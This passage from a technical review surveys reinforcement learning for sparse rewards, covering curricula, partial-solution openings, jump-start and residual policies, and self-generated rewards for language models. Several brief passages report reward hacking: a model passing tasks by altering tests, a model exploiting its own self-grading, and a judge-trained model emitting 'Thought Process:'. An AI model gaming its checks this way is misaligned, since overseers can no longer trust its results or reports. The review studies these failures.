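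The two results probably differ because the easy tasks resembled the hard ones more closely in one case than in the other. Solving the small graphs takes the same search as solving the large ones. In a smaller test with one hard and one easy problem, Qu and colleagues found that a closely related easy problem slightly sped up learning on the hard one, while an unrelated one slowed it greatly.

### Starting partway through a correct solution

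*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes R³, a reverse curriculum for language models. The model first completes solutions that are already written almost to the end, then starts from earlier and earlier points.

POPE, the method that Qu and colleagues developed, uses only one starting point per problem:

1. The program cuts a human-written solution at evenly spaced places and finds the shortest opening from which the untrained model succeeds at least once. If none works, it takes a random opening of less than a quarter of the solution.
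2. It puts each problem into the training set twice, once on its own and once with the opening and an instruction to continue from it.
3. The model trains on both versions with ordinary GRPO. It learns only from the text it writes itself and never practises reproducing the human's.

In the corridor, this resembles the curriculum with only two stages.

The first two columns of results below cover the 256 hard training problems, with no opening supplied. The last column covers new problems from the 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT).

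| Training | Hard problems, one attempt | Hard problems, 16 attempts | HMMT, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 29.1% |
| Hard problems | 13.6% | 32.9% | 31.0% |
| Hard problems, with openings | 15.5% | 42.5% | 37.8% |
| Hard problems and 1,000 easy ones | 2.2% | 25.1% | 37.0% |
| The same, with openings | 14.0% | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Imitating the full human solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 24.5% |

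Openings helped most when easy problems were competing for the updates. Ordinary training also made more progress than the selection of problems would suggest, because a model can fail a problem 128 times in a row and still be able to solve it. If its success rate is 1%, the chance of 128 straight failures is 28%.

A single opening can be enough because the model often restates and rechecks earlier steps as it reasons, so it practises parts of the solution it was given. Qu and colleagues tested this explanation by telling the model not to repeat anything from the opening. It then did better on problems with an opening and worse on problems without one.

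In *Max Out GRPO Signal*, Beliaev (2026) found that smaller models benefited from openings whose length changed during training. Every ten steps, the program measures the success rate and adjusts the length of the openings to keep that rate near 50%, with slightly longer openings for harder problems. Over the last fifth of training, it shortens them all to zero. On 1,000 new problems, Qwen3-1.7B scored 48.2% on single attempts, compared with 36.2% with fixed-length openings and 30.1% with plain GRPO. All three had the same training budget, not counting a preliminary measurement of difficulty.

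Beliaev's trained model also solved about 17% of the training problems that the original model had failed in all 16 attempts, using one unaided attempt per problem. The advantage over plain GRPO shrank as models grew, from 22 points for a 0.6-billion-parameter model to 9 points for a 4-billion-parameter one. Beliaev ran all the models without their "thinking" mode, so they may have rechecked earlier steps less often than the model Qu and colleagues used. That could explain why fixed openings helped Beliaev's models less.

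All these methods need a correct solution to divide into parts, and a model that only continues such solutions may not find other approaches. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) therefore trains language-model agents by first moving the starting point backward along a known solution, then exploring from the beginning using the model's own attempts.

### Generating problems at the edge of ability

A fixed collection of problems eventually runs out of useful ones. Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Learning*, draw new problems from a program with adjustable settings, such as how many numbers an arithmetic puzzle contains. Each combination of settings is a level. After the model has answered a problem several times, the problem gets the score

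ρ = (1 if any answer was right, otherwise 0) − (share of answers that were right).

A problem with 8 answers scores 0.875 if one is correct, 0.5 if four are, and 0 if none or all are. The program trains mainly on the levels with the highest average scores. It also makes small random changes to those levels to produce slightly harder and easier ones, and it tries a few levels from the whole range. With 8 answers, the expected score is highest at a success rate of about 26%, so this method favours harder problems than a 50% target does. On the Dice task, it reached 71.8 after long training, while the comparison methods levelled off at 33.3. This was one of the largest gains across five tasks.

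A program of this kind exists only for puzzles that someone has described by rules. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one language model writes the tasks and solves them, and a code executor checks the tasks and the answers. The model receives one reward for solving tasks and another for proposing tasks that are difficult but learnable.

*The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) tested whether such a loop leads to progress outside the tasks it produces. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on tasks it had written itself, with answers from a code interpreter. It was then tested on a separate exam of 889 items, on which the original model had scored 0. Three separate runs solved an average of 34 items after the first round, 57 after the second and 70 (7.8%) after the third. The original score of 0 doesn't mean that the model could never have solved any of the items, because only its most likely answer to each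 was counted. An earlier version of the experiment had measured progress on the loop's own test questions, but most of that gain came from adapting to the style of the questions.

The writer of the problems can also earn its reward from their effect. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes a method called SOAR, which trains a copy of the solver on a batch of proposed problems and rewards the proposer by the change in accuracy on a reference set:

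reward = accuracy after training − accuracy before

The reference set contains only problems that the original model failed in all 32 attempts, so the proposer has to find intermediate problems that help the model learn to solve them. This takes a lot of compute. In CompassPlay's version, each round required 16 short training runs, and 20 rounds took 109 GPU-hours.

These loops tend to stop expanding. According to the theory in *Can Self-Play Keep Improving Itself?* (2026), one reason is that a model may forget old problems once it stops training on them, even though the new problems build on them. In the paper's analysis, even one step of memory lets the loop tolerate more training error, much as mixing in old starts helped the robots.

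### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches a model anything new. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after training on several mathematics benchmarks. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the original models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. One interpretation is that training makes a model more likely to give answers it could already produce, but lose the ability to produce some others.

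Two other findings support this view. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) nearly matched trained models by sampling answers from an untrained one in a way that favoured text to which it assigned high probability. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts before training and 19 afterwards, and it still solved none of the ten it had failed. Thirty problems are too few to settle the question, and the test covered only one training method.

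Pass@k is also a flawed measure because it counts correct answers reached through faulty reasoning, which become more likely with hundreds of attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) required the reasoning to be correct too, and found that training helped at every k by this stricter measure.

The two curves also cross less often than early studies suggested. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) retested nine public models and found no crossing that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. In a further test on 1,060 new competition problems with longer answers, two 1.5-billion-parameter models showed small crossings, but two larger ones did not.

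An average can also hide gains on individual problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that after training, the model could solve some that it had previously failed 256 times, but could no longer solve a larger number of others. Training only on problems that the model had failed in all 8 attempts raised pass@256 above the original model's on difficult benchmarks.

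*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) provides the clearest case of a model gaining a new ability. It trained a model on programming tasks where the model almost never passed every test, first rewarding the share of tests passed, then only passing all of them. For about 450 steps after the switch, the model still passed every test less than 1% of the time. Then its success rate rose sharply, and its pass@k ended nearly 100 percentage points above the original model's.

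Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new skill. Even with 256 attempts, an untrained agent in the corridor has only about a 0.02% chance of completing the walk. If training raises the reliability of each step from 50% to 99%, the agent completes the walk in 82% of attempts. It has learned no new step, but it can now complete a walk that it almost never completed before. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues similarly that training language models on solvable sub-tasks lets them build solutions absent from the original model.

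The evidence fits each description under different conditions. Ordinary training on a broad mixture mostly makes models more reliable at producing solutions they could already find, and can make them lose rare ones. When researchers gave models an initial source of reward, through easier related tasks, partial solutions or credit for each test, the models learned tasks they had almost always failed. Most of these experiments used models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, so they are weaker evidence about the largest models.

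### When the grader is wrong

As with the robots' goals, a curriculum changes which problems the model answers but does not fix a faulty grader. If a problem's reference answer is wrong, the model still earns reward for giving it.

Selecting problems by difficulty can increase the share of bad ones. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) examined R-Zero, a system in which a model writes its own questions and takes the majority answer as correct. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. R-Zero keeps questions on which between 30% and 80% of the answers agree, and only 27.6% of the questions kept in the fifth round were valid. Answers to a badly posed question tend to disagree, so the filter keeps it as if it were usefully difficult.

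Reward hacking can make a difficulty filter select the wrong tasks in the same way, because a task that the model passes half the time by altering the tests looks ideal for training.

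## Starting from an existing policy

Bootstrapping gives the agent a policy that already earns some reward, such as a controller that an engineer wrote. Unlike a curriculum, it doesn't change the task to make the first reward easier to reach. Faust and colleagues cite residual policy learning as their example of bootstrapping. *Automated Reinforcement Learning* (Refaei Afshar, Vanschoren and colleagues, 2022) gives an older robot experiment as the typical case.

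### Letting someone else drive first

In that experiment, Smart and Kaelbling (2002), in *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Robots*, taught a wheeled robot to steer down a real corridor. The robot received a reward of 10 at the end of the corridor and 0 everywhere else. Training had two phases:

1. A simple controller, or a person with a joystick, drives the robot. The learning program records every state, action and reward, and updates its Q-values from them.
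2. Once the Q-values are good enough, the learned policy takes over the steering and training continues as usual.

This works because Q-learning can learn from actions that another policy chose. Each update uses the highest Q-value in the next state, whatever action that policy takes there, so the learner can end up better than the policy it learns from.

After 30 runs with the controller driving, the learned policy was faster than the best run it had learned from. After another 35 runs with the learned policy in control, it matched one researcher's best run with a joystick. In a second corridor, a person drove quite sloppily in the first phase, and the learner improved in fewer runs. Smart and Kaelbling think this is because a person's driving covers more situations than a controller's.

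Training took about two hours per task. For comparison, the researchers simulated a robot that steered at random, and at best it took slightly over two hours to reach the end of a 10-metre corridor once. On a second task, the robot had to reach a point on an open floor without hitting an obstacle. From three metres away, with no obstacle, only 18.7% of random runs arrived within a week of simulated time. Those runs took six and a half hours on average, longer than the real robot's battery lasted. The real robot could reach the point by itself after 15 examples.

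On both of Smart and Kaelbling's tasks, the final policy was significantly better than every example it had started from. Refaei Afshar and colleagues object that any suboptimal starting policy biases the value function, so the agent learns a suboptimal policy, but this is too strong as a general rule.

### What an imperfect policy is worth

Suppose an existing policy picks the correct action with the same probability at each position of the twenty-step corridor, and the simple Q-learner learns from its episodes without acting. The first completed walk raises the estimate for the correct action at position 19. After that, any episode in which the policy moves from position 18 to 19 raises the estimate at position 18, and so on back to the entrance.

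| Driver correct at each step | Walks the driver completes | Episodes until the learner has every action right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (random) | 1 in 1,048,576 | 2.1 million |
| 70% | 0.08%, or 1 in 1,253 | about 4,200 |
| 90% | 12%, or 1 in 8 | about 72 |

The learner then completes every walk, although the 90% driver it learned from fails 88% of the time. The driver's mistakes do no harm because the estimate for a wrong action stays at 0.

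A neural network is riskier than a table because it also estimates values for actions the driver never tried, and those estimates can be badly wrong. Smart and Kaelbling guarded against this with a method that uses averages of recorded values when a query falls outside its data.

### Learning only the correction

Silver, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Residual Policy Learning*, keep the old policy for good and train a neural network to adjust its actions:

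π_θ(s) = π(s) + f_θ(s)

Here π(s) is the base policy's action in state s, and f_θ(s) is the correction from a network with parameters θ. If the base policy moves a gripper 3 cm to the left and the network outputs 1 cm to the right, the gripper moves 2 cm to the left. The method requires numerical actions, so it doesn't apply directly to the corridor's two-way choice.

The base policy doesn't have to be differentiable, which means that nobody needs to be able to calculate how its output changes with its input or its settings. Silver and colleagues trained with DDPG, which uses a second network, the critic, to estimate the Q-value of each action. DDPG works out how a small change in θ would change the action, and how the new action would change the critic's estimate Q:

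∂Q/∂θ = (∂Q/∂a) · (∂π_θ(s)/∂θ), where ∂π_θ(s)/∂θ = ∂f_θ(s)/∂θ

The base policy drops out of the last term because π(s) doesn't contain θ. The algorithm uses the base policy's output but never its derivative, so the base can be a set of if-then rules or a planner that searches through possible moves.

Silver and colleagues set the last layer of the correction network to zero, so that the combined policy starts out identical to the base policy. They also train the critic alone until its error falls below a threshold, because a new critic's estimates are arbitrary and a policy that followed them would soon lose its initial skill.

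They tested the method on simulated robot arms. In five of the six tasks, the arm received a reward only when the object was at its target. Learning from scratch used the same algorithm, and both learners had hindsight replay:

| Task | Weakness of the base policy | Base success | With correction | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block | Plans coarsely | about 50% | about 100% | about 100% |
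| Push a slippery block | Written for more friction | about 45% | about 100% | about 100% |
| Pick up a block and place it | Overshoots | about 50% | about 100% | about 100%, with nearly ten times the data |
| Drag a block with a hook, noisy sensors | Written for exact positions | about 15% | about 80% | fails |
| Drag varied objects over hidden bumps | Written for a cube on a flat table | 55% | just under 80% | fails |

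In the sixth task, a program had learned the base policy from a model of the arm. The correction improved on that policy and learned faster than a policy trained from scratch.

A base policy could help simply by leading the agent to rewards early on. To test this, Silver and colleagues trained another agent that learned its own complete policy but took the base policy's action on some training steps. On the pushing task, this agent learned almost as fast as the agent that learned a correction, so most of the benefit there came from exploration. But on the noisy hook task, it had barely begun to succeed after 5 million steps. Silver and colleagues suggest that learning a correction may be easier than learning the whole task.

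However, the comparison agent switched between policies from one step to the next, which is a poor way to explore a long task. In the corridor, an agent that follows the 90% policy on half its steps and acts at random on the rest is right 70% of the time. It completes 0.08% of its walks, compared with 12% if it follows the policy on every step. This switching may explain some of the gap on the hook tasks.

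### Handing over earlier and earlier

Jump-start reinforcement learning keeps the old policy's steps together. Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning*, call the old policy the guide:

1. The guide acts for the first h steps of an episode. At first, h is about the number of steps the guide usually needs to finish the task.
2. The new policy acts for the rest of the episode and learns from the result.
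3. When recent performance is close to the best so far, the program lowers h.
4. At h = 0, the new policy does the whole task and the guide is no longer needed.

This creates a reverse curriculum without anyone having to place the robot partway through the task, because the guide takes it there. In the corridor, a guide that chooses correctly 90% of the time at each step reaches position 19 in 13.5% of episodes, and the new policy then has one choice left to guess. Learning all 20 positions this way takes about 130 episodes, compared with 40 when the program can start the agent anywhere. With a guide that chooses correctly 70% of the time, it takes about 5,800.

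Uchendu and colleagues also prove a guarantee. They start from a known problem called the combination lock, which is essentially the corridor with H steps, so random exploration needs about 2^H episodes to find the reward. The guarantee for jump-starting assumes that the guide visits the places the best policy visits:

d*_h(s) / d^g_h(s) ≤ C, for every state s and step h

Here d*_h(s) is the probability that the best policy is in state s at step h, and d^g_h(s) is the same probability for the guide. The guide may choose badly in those states as long as it gets there. With a suitable exploration algorithm, after T episodes the expected return falls short of the best possible by at most a constant times

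C · H^(5/2) · S^(1/2) · A / T^(1/2),

where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. The number of episodes needed therefore grows as a power of H instead of exponentially.

But C can grow exponentially. In the corridor it is 7.4 for a 90% guide, 877 for a 70% guide and 524,288 for a random one, and the required number of episodes grows with the square of C. The guarantee is useful only if the guide gets near the end reasonably often. The guarantee also covers a simplified algorithm that learns one step at a time with the later steps fixed, while the version in the experiments updates all of them.

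In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot had to find its way through mazes. Uchendu and colleagues trained a policy on recorded steps with an algorithm called IQL, then either continued training it directly or used it as the guide for a new policy. These are average scores out of 100 over 20 runs:

| Recorded steps | Medium maze, IQL | Medium maze, jump-start | Large maze, IQL | Large maze, jump-start |
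|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 16.7 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| 100,000 | 32.8 | 86.7 | 2.6 | 36.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 92.8 | 91.1 | 62.4 | 62.9 |

The jump-start helped most with a moderate amount of data. With a million steps, IQL did as well without it. On another task, opening a door with a robot hand, the jump-start did worse than IQL given 100,000 recorded steps (28.5 against 50.2).

The researchers also trained a simulated arm to grasp objects using camera images. With 20 demonstrations, the learning algorithm QT-Opt never succeeded on its own but succeeded 91% of the time with a jump-start. With 2,000 demonstrations, the success rates were 92% without the jump-start and 93% with it. Handing over control at a random step in each episode gave similar final results, though learning was slower at first. As with the random starting positions in the corridor, reaching useful states seems to matter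 more than the order in which the agent practises them.

### Fine-tuning robots that learned by imitation

The starting policy for a robot now often comes from behaviour cloning, which trains a network to reproduce the actions in demonstrations. A cloned policy performs poorly in situations that few demonstrations cover. A small error takes the robot into a situation that no demonstration covers, where it makes larger errors.

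Continuing to train a cloned network with reinforcement learning can destroy the policy it has learned. *Residual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (Alakuijala, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, 2021) found that success fell to nearly 0% in simulated tasks and did not recover. The demonstrations contained no rewards, so they had trained the policy but not the critic. The new critic's updates ruined the visual features that the two networks shared. Freezing the visual layers helped only on some of the easier tasks. When the researchers instead froze the whole cloned policy and trained a correction to its actions, success dipped slightly at most and then rose. Successful episodes also became 21% shorter on average.

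Uchendu and colleagues saw a similar decline when they paired a trained policy with an untrained critic. Even residual policy learning had an early dip in Silver and colleagues' experiments. A stricter threshold for the critic made the dip smaller but hardly changed the total training time, so the stricter threshold matters mainly on a physical robot, where a period of poor performance can break something. Smart and Kaelbling's robot also got worse briefly when the learned policy took control. They attribute this to the policy running into new situations more often than the driver had.

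*Grasp and Motion Planning for Dexterous Manipulation for the Real Robot Challenge* (Yoneda, Schaff and colleagues, 2021) describes a robotics competition entry that added learned corrections to existing controllers. The team trained in simulation, starting with a million steps on the value function alone before allowing any correction, and transferred the corrections unchanged to a real three-fingered robot. The corrections raised the average score at three of four difficulty levels when added to a motion-planning controller, but at only one when added to a simpler force controller. Each average covers ten episodes with very uneven results, so the difference between the controllers is suggestive at best.

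Robots can now learn corrections in the real world too. *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies* (2025) describes ResFiT, which trained a wheeled humanoid with two five-fingered hands to pass a package from one hand to the other, using only a success signal as the reward. As far as its researchers know, this was the first successful real-world reinforcement learning on a humanoid with dexterous hands.

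Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026), in *Res-HIL*, added human help. A robot arm acts on a frozen cloned policy plus a learned correction, and an operator takes over when the arm is about to fail. The program uses each takeover in two ways. It trains the correction towards the difference between the person's action and the base policy's, and it adds a small penalty to the three actions just before the person stepped in. Training lasted 20 minutes for the easier peg task and 45 minutes for the others. These are final success rates in per cent:

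| Method | Peg, easier | Peg, harder | Vent lid | Cable, two cameras | Cable, three cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, 20 demonstrations | 36 | 28 | 44 | 46 | 70 |
| Cloning, 100 demonstrations | 84 | 60 | 80 | 80 | 92 |
| Correction without human help (ResFiT), 100 demonstrations | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole policy with human help (HIL-SERL), 20 demonstrations | 100 | 94 | 84 | 0 | 0 |
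| Correction with human help (Res-HIL), 20 demonstrations | 100 | 96 | 100 | 88 | 100 |

ResFiT scored far below cloning with the same number of demonstrations. Since it worked on the humanoid, the most likely explanation is that 20 to 45 minutes was too short for it to recover from an early drop. Adding a correction to a frozen policy can evidently make it perform worse.

Res-HIL with 20 demonstrations beat cloning with 100, but it didn't save much human time. Recording 100 demonstrations took 30 to 60 minutes, depending on the task. Recording 20 and then supervising the training would take roughly 25 to 60 minutes, although the operator only has to step in now and then during training.

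On the easier peg task, Iavorskaia and colleagues also removed one component at a time. Without the zero start, training took 16 minutes instead of 8 but still reached 100% success. Without direct training on the operator's corrections, success reached only 20% in half an hour. Training directly on the corrections therefore contributed much more than the zero start.

### Supervised examples for language models

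Reinforcement learning for a language model nearly always starts from an existing policy, because the model has already learned to predict text. Developers often add supervised fine-tuning, a form of behaviour cloning in which the model learns to reproduce worked answers instead of movements.

Starting from an existing policy is mainly useful for making success frequent enough that GRPO gets groups with both right and wrong answers. GRPO has no critic to train, so it avoids the problem that ruined the cloned robot policies.

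In 2025, DeepSeek trained one model without supervised fine-tuning and one with it. The first, R1-Zero, was a pretrained model trained further by reinforcement learning alone. It learned to reason well, but its answers were hard to read and mixed languages. For the next model, R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned on thousands of worked examples, partly to make the output readable, which a check of the final answer doesn't reward.

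Examples can also do harm. In Qu and colleagues' experiments, imitating complete human solutions barely helped on the hard training problems and lowered the model's score on new ones. Their method, POPE, did much better. It resembles a jump-start that uses a written solution as the guide.

### Policies that never succeed

A policy that never completes its task can still be a good starting point if it chooses the wrong action in only a few places. Suppose a controller for the corridor is always wrong at position 10 and right everywhere else, so it never completes the walk. An agent that follows this controller but reverses each action with 5% probability completes the walk in about one of every 53 episodes. If the controller is wrong at two positions, the agent succeeds in about one of every 1,000 episodes, and at three, about one of every 19,000.

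A jump-start works less well with a controller like this. The guide never gets past position 10, so the new policy has to find the last ten steps by itself, which takes about 1,024 episodes. The theoretical guarantee doesn't apply, because C is infinite. In the maze experiments, with guides trained on only 1,000 recorded steps, every score in the medium and large mazes was 0.

However, a guide trained for a different task may be enough. Uchendu and colleagues trained one to lift any object, which it did 90% of the time. It lifted the particular object they wanted only 5% of the time, by chance. Using it as a guide for learning to lift that object still gave much better results than QT-Opt without a jump-start.

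### Inherited habits

Uchendu and colleagues warn that a new policy can pick up the biases of its guide. In their example, a guide that stands still in a small maze makes learning slower than random exploration until the program phases it out.

Some methods therefore stop the guidance as soon as they can. *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents* (2026) uses guidance from a large model that turns camera images and instructions into robot actions. The model suggests only the direction of a movement, and only on some steps, while the learner works out the size. In the experiments, the reward often hovered around 2 while the learner was stuck, and learning was reliable once the reward passed 3, so the program turned the guidance off at that point. Lasting guidance from a poor teacher can do harm, according to the paper.

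Residual policy learning keeps the base policy, so the base policy's behaviour is harder to train away, which can be an advantage. In Iavorskaia and colleagues' vent task, the robot had to insert one edge of a lid before the other, because pushing the lid straight through could damage the parts. The robot that learned a whole policy pushed it straight through in 16% of trials. The robot that learned a correction followed the demonstrated order every time, probably in part because its training penalised large corrections. It was also slower, taking 6.0 seconds for a successful insertion, compared with 2.0 for the robot that learned a whole policy.

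The base policy in that task supplied information about how people wanted the job done, but only by making some behaviour more likely, without changing the reward. In CoastRunners, a boat that started from a policy of racing properly might never have found the lagoon, but circling there would still have scored higher than finishing the race.

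## Rewards made from the learner's own estimates

An agent can make extra reward out of what it has learned so far in the current run. In games and robotics, this bootstrapped reward usually comes from the agent's value estimates or its past episodes. A language model can earn it for giving consistent answers, for being confident in them, or for rating them highly. Nobody has to write such a reward or label data for it, but the learner's mistakes carry over into the reward.

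### The value estimate as a potential

Since nobody knows the ideal shaping potential in advance, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, use the agent's current estimate of each state's value:

Φ(s) = η · max Q(s, a), taken over all actions a.

The number η (eta) sets the strength of the shaping. The added reward is still γΦ(s') − Φ(s), but the potential now changes whenever the Q-values do. The original shaping theorem assumes a fixed potential, so the method needs its own proof. Adamczyk and colleagues show that repeated updates converge if

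−1 < η < (1 − γ)/(1 + γ).

The Q-values then settle at the unshaped ones minus a fixed amount for each state, so the best action stays the best.

In the corridor, every Q-value is 0 before the first success, so the potential and the bonus are 0 too, and the agent still waits about a million episodes for that success. Afterwards, a step from position 18 to position 19 earns a bonus. The bonus can raise the estimate at position 18 more than ordinary Q-learning would, but the simple Q-learner responds only to which estimate is higher. It needs about 2.1 million episodes to learn the whole walk, with or without a small bonus of this kind.

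Position 19 also shows why η has a limit. The shaped reward for finishing is 1 minus η times the current estimate. If each update replaces the old estimate with the new one, an η of 0.5 produces estimates of 1, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.625, which settle at 2/3. An η of 2 produces 1, −1, 3 and −5, and the swings keep growing. But if each update moves the estimate only a tenth of the way to the new one, the estimates settle at 1/3 even with an η of 2.

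Adamczyk and colleagues added the shaping to DQN and trained it on 40 Atari games for 10 million steps each, with a discount factor of 0.99. At that discount factor, the proof allows η up to about 0.005, but the best value overall in the experiments was about 2. The gap may arise because neural networks learn in small steps, which the proof doesn't cover.

With shaping, the median score over the 40 games rose from 45% to 60% of human level. The researchers also compared plain DQN with the best of six values of η in each game. Shaping improved the score by more than 10% in 21 games, more than doubled it in five, and lowered it in six. Because they chose the best η after seeing the scores, these counts are somewhat better than a user could expect.

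Part of the gain may come from faster updates. Adamczyk and colleagues prove that, for a simple learner that estimates only state values, their shaping is equivalent to multiplying the learning rate by 1 + η and dividing the reward by the same number. The equivalence is looser for DQN, but every Atari run used the same nominal learning rate, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of faster updates from any other effect of the shaping. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, lists as unresolved the link between how fast a reward adapts and how stable the learner stays.

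### Learning a dense reward from rankings

Memarian, Goo and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Online Reward Shaping in Sparse-Reward Environments*, replace the sparse reward altogether while the agent trains:

1. The agent records its episodes, and the program calculates the sparse return of each.
2. A neural network assigns a reward to every step. The program trains it on pairs of episodes, so that the episode with the higher sparse return also gets the higher total from the network. The loss is the Bradley–Terry formula that R∗ uses.
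3. The agent trains on the network's reward and collects more episodes. The program updates the network after every 1,000 steps.

The researchers tested this on six MuJoCo locomotion tasks. Instead of giving the usual reward at each step, they gave the total every 20 steps. The SAC algorithm learned faster with the learned reward than with this delayed reward on all six tasks. It did about as well as with the original step-by-step reward on every task except HalfCheetah, and on Swimmer it learned a better policy.

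A reward every 20 steps is delayed but not rare, so even a random policy produces episodes with different returns, which can be ranked. In the corridor, the network has nothing to learn from until the first success, because every episode before it has a return of 0.

Memarian and colleagues prove that if two rewards rank all possible stretches of behaviour identically, they have the same best policies, provided that actions have predictable results. In the corridor, every stretch that leaves out the final step has a return of 0, so a new reward that ranks stretches identically must give all of these equal totals, however long they are. Only a reward of 0 on every step before the last can do that, which is the sparse reward again. A learned reward that helps in the corridor must therefore rank some stretches differently. The researchers acknowledge that their experiments don't strictly meet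 the theorem's assumptions.

### Rewarding the most common answer

Language models usually have a better starting point than the corridor agent because they already produce some correct answers, but it is hard to know which ones are correct. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's most common answer as an estimate. The model writes 64 answers to a question, and the program treats the most common final answer as correct. It then trains the model on 32 of the 64 with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 to answers that match the most common one and 0 to the rest.

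The researchers call this test-time reinforcement learning because the model trains on the test questions, without seeing the answers. The scores below are percentages before and after training. AMC is a set of American competition problems, MATH-500 has 500 mathematics problems of mixed difficulty, and GPQA covers graduate-level science.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
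| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking mode off | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

The baseline in each case is the same model before training. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned almost as well from majority votes as from the true answers. Mehrish and Vascon (2026), in *CoRE*, later found that majority voting produced an average gain of 20.4 points across seven models and five benchmarks.

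To see what the vote does, suppose a question has two possible answers and the model's samples are independent:

| Chance that each sample is right | Correct majority among 9 | Correct majority among 99 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 73% | 98% |
| 40% | 27% | 2% |

Taking more samples makes the majority vote more consistent, even when the majority is wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of error. The error from having too few samples shrinks exponentially as the number of samples grows, but the error from a model that favours the wrong answer does not shrink, and in general nobody can detect it without outside information.

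Training then widens the lead. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out how far one vote can move the model. If the majority answer has probability p, and training on that vote runs to completion, the new probability is

p' = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p),

where β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the previous policy. With β = 1, a leading answer goes from 60% to 80%, then 92%, then 97%. If the leading answer is wrong, the right one falls from 40% to 20%, 8% and 3%. Real training moves only part of the way after each vote, but in the same direction.

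A wrong majority answer does less harm when a question has many possible answers. On AIME 2024, the majority answer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right for 37% of questions at the start of training, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. Wrong answers usually differ from each other, so most of them correctly get a reward of 0 even when the majority answer is also wrong. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit" and see it as a main reason the method works.

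The rewards are less useful than the 92% accuracy suggests. Suppose 10 of 64 answers agree on a wrong number, 4 are right, and 50 are scattered among other wrong numbers. The 50 scattered answers correctly get 0, so 78% of the rewards are accurate. But GRPO gives the 10 matching answers an advantage of about 2.3 and the rest, including the 4 right ones, about −0.4, so the update still favours the wrong number.

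A better explanation is that what a model learns from one question carries over to others. On AMC, the trained 1.5-billion-parameter model scored over 20 points higher on single attempts than the original model had scored by majority vote. That couldn't happen if training only made each question's original majority answer more likely. To test such transfer directly, He and colleagues used a reward for confidence and trained a model on single problems where its most confident answer was mostly wrong. The model stayed wrong on those problems but began solving two others it had previously failed.

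Some of what carries over is probably just learning to finish an answer in the expected format, which would help most on problems the model could already solve. When Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained on the easiest MATH-500 problems, its average answer shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624 and its accuracy rose by 45 points. On the hardest problems, accuracy rose by only 17 points.

### Rewarding confidence and self-approval

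A confidence reward is calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to its own tokens, so it doesn't need a vote. He et al. compared several versions. One multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. Another, called self-certainty, measures how far the model's prediction for each next token is from an even spread over its vocabulary, then averages this over the answer. Others reward low entropy, meaning little uncertainty about the next token.

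Each formula can reward something other than a good answer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the product of the probabilities is 0.35 for a 10-token answer and 0.00003 for a 100-token answer. The model trained on this reward learned to give answers that were too short. Models rewarded for low entropy learned to repeat themselves, since repeated text is easy to predict.

A model can also grade its own answers in words. He et al. tried this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model wrote a solution, then judged, in response to a separate prompt, whether it was correct, and this judgment was the reward. Two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, improved more with this reward than with one based on entropy. The judgments became less accurate around step 200, apparently because the model had begun to exploit its own grading,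 but they recovered and the true success rate kept rising.

Countdown suits self-grading because checking an answer is much easier than finding one. But the 1.7-billion-parameter base model succeeded with only one of two grading prompts. A version already trained to follow instructions succeeded with both, improving from above 60% to above 80%.

Grading is less reliable when the model has to judge an argument. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a training run in which one language model judged another's answers. The judge tended to accept text that opened like reasoning. By the end, 94% of the trained model's outputs were "Thought Process:".

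### Rising and then collapsing

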